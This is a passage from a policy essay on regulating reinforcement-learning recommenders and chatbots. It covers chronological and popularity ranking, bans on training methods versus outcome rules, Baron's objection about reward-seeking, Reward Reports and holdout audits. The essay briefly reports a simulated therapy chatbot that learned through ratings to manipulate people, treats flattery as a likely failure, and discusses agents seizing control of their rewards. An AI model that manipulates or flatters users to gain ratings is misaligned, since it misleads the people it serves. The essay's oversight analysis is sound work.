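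A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, including spammers. If fifty of a user's contacts share the same post, the platform still has to decide whether she sees it once or fifty times. Stray says a chronological baseline makes no sense for YouTube, Spotify or Amazon. Sorting by popularity has its own bias. He cites a study by Nematzadeh and colleagues in which popularity helped good items rise only when exploring the alternatives took a moderate amount of effort. When it took more or less effort, popularity was more likely to lower quality.

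A court might also decide that the draft rule forbids sorting by views, one of the options the bill treated as safe. The software counts what people watch, shows them what others have watched most, and counts again. This is close to how a simple learning system that never explores updates its running estimates.

Supporters of a ban object to software that finds out what works on each person. A chronological feed doesn't do that, even if it shows a lot of spam, so supporters don't have to claim that any ranking is neutral. Stray's point is a stronger objection to laws that punish harmful effects, because those laws require decisions that a ban on the method doesn't. To regulate outcomes directly, he writes, authorities would have to decide what to measure and how, how to establish causes, how to separate people's own behaviour from the algorithm's effects, and where to set the limit for a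 bad outcome. They would have to decide all this separately for news, music, shopping and so on.

A ban by training method would require legislators to accept whatever replaces the banned ranking. In Meta's election experiments, switching to chronological order increased untrustworthy content and did not demonstrably reduce polarisation.

### Whether software seeks reward

The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that the *Science* article misdescribes reinforcement learning. In *Existential risks from AI* (2024), a post on his blog Judgment Misguided, he explains that in psychology a reward can be simply an event that makes the preceding response more likely next time, whether or not the learner values it. A learner of this kind doesn't try to get rewards, so it has no motive to seize control of them. Engineers could add a sense of self-interest, but Baron thinks this wouldn't improve the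 system's work and might distract from it. He argues that if they did, they should add morality as well.

Baron is right about the simplest systems, in which raising a video's estimate after a click doesn't involve wanting clicks. But some RL systems also build a model of how the world responds to their actions and use it to compare possible plans. Such a system picks a plan because it predicts more reward from that plan, whether or not the system values anything in Baron's sense. Cohen and colleagues want to ban these planning agents, so his objection mostly doesn't apply to their proposal.

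The disagreement matters little for training on human responses, because a system without goals of its own can still learn to manipulate people. Training made the simulated therapy chatbot more likely to give the replies that were rewarded, without the chatbot needing to want high ratings, which is the process Baron describes.

Baron also writes about people's aversion to algorithms, and in that work he asks of any error-prone system, "compared to what?" This question is harder for supporters of the ban, because without users' ratings companies would rely more on paid raters, who also make mistakes.

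### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose documentation instead of a ban. Many AI developers already publish model cards, which describe a finished model and its recommended uses, and datasheets, which describe a set of data. A Reward Report would describe what the developer trains the system to increase, and why. The developer would write it before release and revise it afterwards. The white paper lists six parts. In the table below, the examples for a chatbot trained on thumbs-up are invented:

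| Part | What the developer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Developer, dates of deployment, contact | Released in May to all adult users |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, performance and oversight metrics, possible failures | More thumbs-up; flattery is a likely failure |
| Institutional interface | Agencies and stakeholders, computing needs, explanations, recourse | Where users can complain |
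| Implementation | Reward, algorithm, measurements, data flow, limitations | Thumbs-up has weight 0.2; few answers get a rating |
| Evaluation | Tests, their validity and the standards to meet | Replies to users who describe an addiction |
| Maintenance | Reporting schedule, triggers for an update, log of changes | Revise if agreement with false claims rises by two points |

The developer would also record the rewards and features it considered and rejected. If engineers had proposed a penalty for flattery and managers had dropped it, the report would include that decision. An update could follow new test results, a change in the setting where people use the system, or an interaction between the two. The log of changes would show when a new behaviour appeared and whether the developer then reconsidered the reward.

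A system that retrains every two hours goes through more than 4,000 versions a year, so a useful log can't have an entry for each. It could record changes to the reward, the permitted actions and the learning rule, all of which the Oralytics researchers fixed in their protocol. Stray suggests a similar change log for platforms, with an explanation of each major change and the data behind it. He expects more from this than from publishing code, which is long and hard to interpret, and may reveal nothing about what happens to users.

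Gilbert and colleagues also want people to use the reports in court. They call the reports "design receipts" because each one connects a harm to a choice somebody made. A company whose own report listed flattery as a possible failure could hardly claim the flattery was unforeseeable. The reports could also help competition authorities by showing whether a dominant company had rejected designs that were fairer to its rivals.

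A documentation requirement would avoid most of the objections to a ban. It wouldn't take the code editor or the health app off the market, and it wouldn't restrict safety training. A company also couldn't necessarily evade it by changing its training method, because Gilbert and colleagues intend the reports to cover AI beyond RL, and a company that trains a model to imitate its best-rated answers is still optimising for ratings.

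A Reward Report doesn't prohibit anything, so a company could accurately report that it rewards a companion chatbot for long conversations and continue to do so. The white paper says that technology companies are not held to the ethical standards for human experiments, although any RL optimisation involves such experimentation. Outsiders would learn about the experiment from a Reward Report, but the company wouldn't need its users' consent. The white paper's key recommendation also concerns external oversight in "safety-critical domains", and a maker of companion apps would surely deny that it works in one.

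Stray warns that disclosure can even discourage companies from looking for harm. In an example from his slides, teenagers told Facebook in focus groups that counts of "likes" made them anxious, so the company hid the counts in a trial and measured well-being, which did not change. The public learned of this from leaked documents. A company that had to publish every such result might prefer not to measure well-being.

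The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) would address this by making the research compulsory. The institute wants platforms to run "holdout" experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results, and submit to independent audits. Platforms would also have to disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that design their recommenders. That would reveal human-driven RL, since a team judged on viewing time will tend to raise it by whatever method the law allows.

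A year-long comparison could detect slow changes that the three-month election experiments may have missed. But the policy of a continuously learning feed changes even when nobody touches the design, so the platform would have to freeze the holdout group's policy as well as exempt the group from design changes. The frozen policy would not have been trained on the year's new videos and events, so some of the difference between the groups would come from the policy being out of date.
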